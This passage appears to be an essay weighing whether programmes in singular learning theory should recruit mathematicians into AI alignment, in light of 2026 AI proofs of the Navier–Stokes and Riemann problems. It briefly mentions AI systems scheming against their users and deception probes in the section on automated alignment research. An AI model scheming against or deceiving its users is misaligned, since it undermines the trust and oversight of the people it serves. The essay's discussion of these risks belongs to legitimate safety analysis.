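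Much more money may be coming. Stan describes a next wave of $40 billion a year that depends on two AI companies going public. If even a tiny fraction of that reached AI safety, grants would be much easier to get and supervisors would be even scarcer. Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target if its approach works. That would be $1 billion or more, about 5% of what Tuna and Moskovitz had left in late 2025. Unless new donors had arrived, a request of that size would be far more likely than the initial one to take money from experiments.

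## How AI that proves theorems changes the choice

In 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. This affects the dispute over SLT because it changes what mathematicians would do if no SLT programme recruited them, and it may change what alignment research needs them for.

### Three results and how far people have checked them

In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, mathematicians widely considered the result good enough for a top journal.

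OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a bigger result on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked together to show that it can. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

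Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

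The third result is the most famous. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "that both the statement and the proof" were correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general one that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

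Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge and Claude produced a proof, though nobody can yet explain why it works. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts.

### What mathematicians are doing about it

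*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a forum post by an academic mathematician, reports that the author's colleagues hear almost daily of an amateur who got a chatbot to produce a theorem that would have made a career. Senior researchers are leaving for AI companies, according to the post. Colleagues still react to the author's warnings about AI with disbelief, as they did a year earlier, but now they also ask what they should do.

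This is one person's account, posted on a forum whose readers already worry about AI, but others are similar. In early October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers at once. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech newspaper report, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that the papers settled 16 problems he had worked on for years, and he cried so loudly that he woke his daughter.

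Mathematicians who doubt that anyone will need their next theorem may take much less persuading to change field, because they give up less by leaving. Myers estimated that scientists want a great deal of money to alter their research, but the biomedical researchers he studied expected their old topics to remain worth studying. In an essay urging colleagues to move into AI safety, the mathematician alkjash says that it is now easy to get worried doctoral students and postdocs into a reading group on alignment, if only as a backup plan. Alkjash also predicts that mathematicians may soon find it easier to get money from AI safety donors than from the US National Science Foundation.

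Jacob Tsimerman moved into AI safety without any such programme. He works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, and won a Fields Medal in July 2026, at 38. After the ceremony, he said he was joining OpenAI to work on safety.

Jacob Tsimerman had been worried about AI for some time, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on the ways it might kill most or all of humanity. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time, and a machine-learning lab the best place for him to work on it. He told Quanta Magazine that he expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because a conventional project might prepare them for a career that no longer exists.

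Tsimerman is almost exactly the kind of person SLT's supporters hope to attract, and he came to alignment without SLT. His interest is still mathematical. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reports that he wants to apply his field's formal languages and verification methods to AI, and Quanta Magazine adds that he hopes for proofs that systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways. His case is therefore good evidence that geometers can be drawn to alignment without singularities, but weaker evidence that they would come without any mathematics to attract them.

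Murfet left pure mathematics because he felt much the same loss of purpose, but years earlier, when few of his colleagues did. As more mathematicians feel it, SLT probably deserves less credit for each one who moves into alignment research.

A Fields medallist has unusual options, though. OpenAI would probably have hired Tsimerman whatever he wanted to study. An unknown geometer with no programming experience can't count on that, and a mathematical fellowship may be one of the few ways into alignment research.

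### A collection of problems for mathematicians

Lionel Levine, a mathematician, is trying to give other mathematicians more AI safety problems to choose from. His project, which he announced in the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, began as a survey paper, *Math for AI Safety: An Invitation for Mathematicians*. While he was writing it, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, which he organised into eight research agendas and put online for others to work on.

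AI systems can evidently produce open problems faster than anyone can read them, but it is harder to tell whether these particular problems are worth solving. In the same discussion, one commenter complained that many existing alignment problems are ill-defined or too hard. For example, decision theorists want to reason about what would follow if some logical truth were false, but nobody can say what properties such a "counterlogical" should have. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed. Benson-Tilsen, who had criticised the MATS study, doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter, and suggested that mathematicians work on enhancing human intelligence instead.

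Levine announced his collection just after it went online, so it couldn't yet be judged, but it could eventually provide evidence about SLT. If mathematicians new to AI safety contributed about equally to all eight agendas, that would suggest that mathematical problems in general attract them. If they contributed mostly to the one closest to geometry, SLT's supporters would have a better case.

Another commenter asked whether turning alignment into neat mathematical puzzles had ever brought in anyone who would otherwise have lost interest. Murfet may be an example, but a public list of problems could make it possible to count such people.

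### The break-even share when AI companies are hiring

The original net-gain formula put the break-even share of displaced researchers at 0.4, on the assumption that no recruit would otherwise have built AI capabilities. That assumption is harder to defend now that AI companies are hiring prominent mathematicians. Suppose that a fifth of recruits would have done capabilities work, so c = 0.2, and that a year of it does as much harm as half a year of experiments does good, so h = 0.5. Diverting them is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per recruit per year, and the break-even share rises to

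b = 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5.

Among the thirteen early SLT researchers, the displaced share was plausibly between 15% and 46%. A group with the same mix, recruited today, would produce a net gain of about 0.35 per recruit per year if the share were 15%, and about 0.04 if it were 46%. Under the old assumption, a 46% share gave a small loss.

However, this holds *b* constant, and the same events may be raising it. If more mathematicians are already looking for a way into AI safety, more of them will find one without SLT. If the displaced share rises by a tenth, the benefit of the higher break-even value disappears. The value of *c* may also be lower than 0.2. NPR reports that twenty-five Fields medallists signed a statement in September that criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians, and some of their colleagues may not want to work for those companies at any salary.

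The "Doom" post mainly aimed to get mathematicians to hear the basic arguments about risk before they took jobs at AI companies, and treated getting them to work on alignment as a stretch goal. According to the post, talking a substantial number of them out of those jobs would be much easier than retraining them.

On the numbers above, recruiting a mathematician who was about to build AI capabilities is worth 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 a year. Persuading the same person to stay at the university is worth 0.5 and uses no mentoring. A few conversations may therefore achieve more than half the benefit. The author has convinced about 20 people this way that the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, but all were friends, colleagues or students, and the author expects strangers to be harder to persuade.

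All this assumes that the mathematician would do harm at an AI company, which many people dispute. Tsimerman says safety research is best done there. His view has some support, since the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both came from internal models that outsiders could not use. Even Resolution, which chose to stay independent, accepts that people with close access to the newest models are best placed to solve some problems. A commenter on the "Doom" post added that joining a company is more reasonable if the main danger is people misusing AI.

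Resolution's founders give two reasons for staying outside the AI companies. If they find that alignment is harder than the companies assume, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all empirical, and that a newcomer with a different plan will struggle to keep to it.

Someone who joins a company to do safety research doesn't belong in *c*. If an SLT programme had recruited Tsimerman in August 2026, it would have moved him from one kind of safety work to another. For those who would work on capabilities, the answer depends on *h*. If their work does no net harm, the break-even share returns to 0.4. A mathematician whose job is to make models better at mathematics is a difficult case. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the reasoning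 behind the Riemann proof may resemble the reasoning needed to improve AI systems, but concedes that nobody knows.

### Theory as a filter for automated research

AI systems can now run experiments as well as write proofs. If a research group can produce a thousand results a week, its main difficulty will be telling real progress from apparent. Resolution argues that theory helps because it supplies a second kind of test. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough argument is worth hundreds of experiments.

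A second test could remove many of the bad ideas that experiments let through. In a hypothetical case, an AI system proposes 1,000 ways to make a model safer, of which ten would work. Experiments pass nine of the ten, but also a tenth of the 990 failures, through luck or poor measurement. That leaves 9 good ideas among 108, or 8%. If theorists then apply an equally accurate test whose mistakes are unrelated to the experiments' mistakes, about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones remain, so 45% of the remaining ideas work.

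The mistakes may well be related, especially if the same AI system designs the experiment and writes the proof. If half of the 99 bad ideas that passed the experiments also pass the second test, only 14% of the ideas that pass both tests work. Resolution intends to have models from different families check each other, which should help if those models don't miss the same errors.

Some supporters of theory go further and argue that using AI to develop theory benefits safety more than capabilities. A company can make a model more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works. A safeguard for a superintelligent system may have to work the first time, so its builders depend more on theory. If AI gets good at mathematics before it gets good at AI research, there may be a period when people can verify and understand models faster than companies improve them.

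The 2026 results support part of this, because progress in mathematics has been surprisingly fast. But theory can also help capabilities, as Murfet recognised. An AI system that can prove almost any well-defined statement is useful for safety only if somebody can write down statements worth proving, and alignment has very few of these.

Suppose a theorist working on debate asks such a system to prove that the honest debater wins. The system might return a valid proof that assumes each debater spots every flaw in the other's argument. Lean would accept the proof, but its assumption rules out obfuscated arguments, the obstacle that had stopped the theorist. The people who checked the Riemann proof could compare its statement with one mathematicians had already agreed on, but nobody has written an agreed definition of an AI system that is trying to do what a human wants.

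Resolution shares some of these doubts. Its founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against their users. Language models make mistakes, and some will be very hard to catch where researchers rely on taste to judge the work. The founders cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and co-authors, for a detailed treatment. A formal proof would not remove the problem, because Resolution expects its theories to describe simplified versions of real systems.

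Understanding a proof therefore also matters more in alignment than one might expect. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as Hindustan Times reports. For a theorem about prime numbers, a certificate settles whether the theorem is true. But SLT's theorems concern idealised learners, and developers want to know about real networks. An experimenter would not learn which assumptions she can drop from a certified proof millions of lines long.

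### Which kind of judgement stays scarce

AI is making the routine parts of both jobs faster. If AI systems can work out a model's exact learning coefficient in an afternoon, SLT researchers could test their LLC estimates against far more models than the deep linear networks they rely on now. SLT would become more useful and need fewer geometers to do calculations, but someone would still have to decide which models resemble a language model closely enough to be worth testing.

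In theoretical work, people are mostly left to choose definitions and theorems. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In experimental work, people still have to decide what to measure and whether a result means what it seems to. For instance, a probe meant to detect deception might only be detecting long answers.

These skills are similar, but people who lack them get more help from experiments than from proofs. If the experimenter tries her probe on short lies and long truths, she will soon find out whether it is detecting length instead of lying. A theorist who has chosen the wrong definition may get a correct proof and no sign that the definition is wrong. Good judgement about definitions is therefore probably the scarcer skill, and a field with hundreds of experimenters may need a few people who have it. That doesn't mean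 the field needs many mathematicians. alkjash claims that nobody has better research taste than mathematicians, which may be true within mathematics, but a geometer has had little practice judging definitions of honesty or intent.

Errors in AI-written proofs are also harder to notice. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how experienced mathematicians notice that an argument "smells" wrong before they find the error. A person who lacks intuition tends to make other, more visible mistakes. An AI system produces text that looks like a good proof whether or not it is one, so the usual warning signs are missing. Lean can catch a false step, but it can't determine whether a theorem is relevant.

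AI raises the value of SLT work relative to experiments if it speeds up theorists more than experimenters, and lowers it if the reverse is true. Suppose theorists spend a fifth of their time choosing definitions and the rest on proofs, while experimenters spend three tenths of theirs on judgement and the rest on code and waiting. If AI took over everything except choosing definitions and judgement, a theorist could do five times as much and an experimenter about 3.3 times as much. The value of a year of SLT would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 years of experiments, and the break-even share in the original formula would rise from 0.4 to 0.65. If the two proportions were swapped, a year of SLT would instead be equivalent to about 0.33 years of experiments, and the break-even share would fall to 0.23.

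Nobody has measured these proportions. Proofs also cost money. The Navier–Stokes agents alone generated about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for their models. If a million tokens cost $10, that one theorem would have cost $1.3 million. Resolution can afford a few such attempts, but a doctoral student cannot. Experiments are limited by time, because a coding agent can write the program in minutes but still has to wait for the model to train.

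Coding agents also weaken one of the better arguments for SLT, that a geometer can start work on it sooner. If agents write most of her code and she can learn to run experiments in one year instead of the two assumed earlier, SLT is the better choice only over periods shorter than a year and a half, down from three and a half years. The argument still holds for people who expect transformative AI almost immediately, and for geometers who would refuse to do experiments even if they were easy.

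It is somewhat doubtful that taste will stay scarce, because similar predictions have turned out wrong. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao thought that resolving deep conjectures was still beyond a fully autonomous AI. Six months later, OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Understanding AI, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

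Resolution expects that machines can learn research taste, and it plans to record how its experts use theirs, partly so that models can acquire it. AI may therefore be able to replace a mathematician hired for her judgement within a few years. A two-year training programme would use up much of that time.
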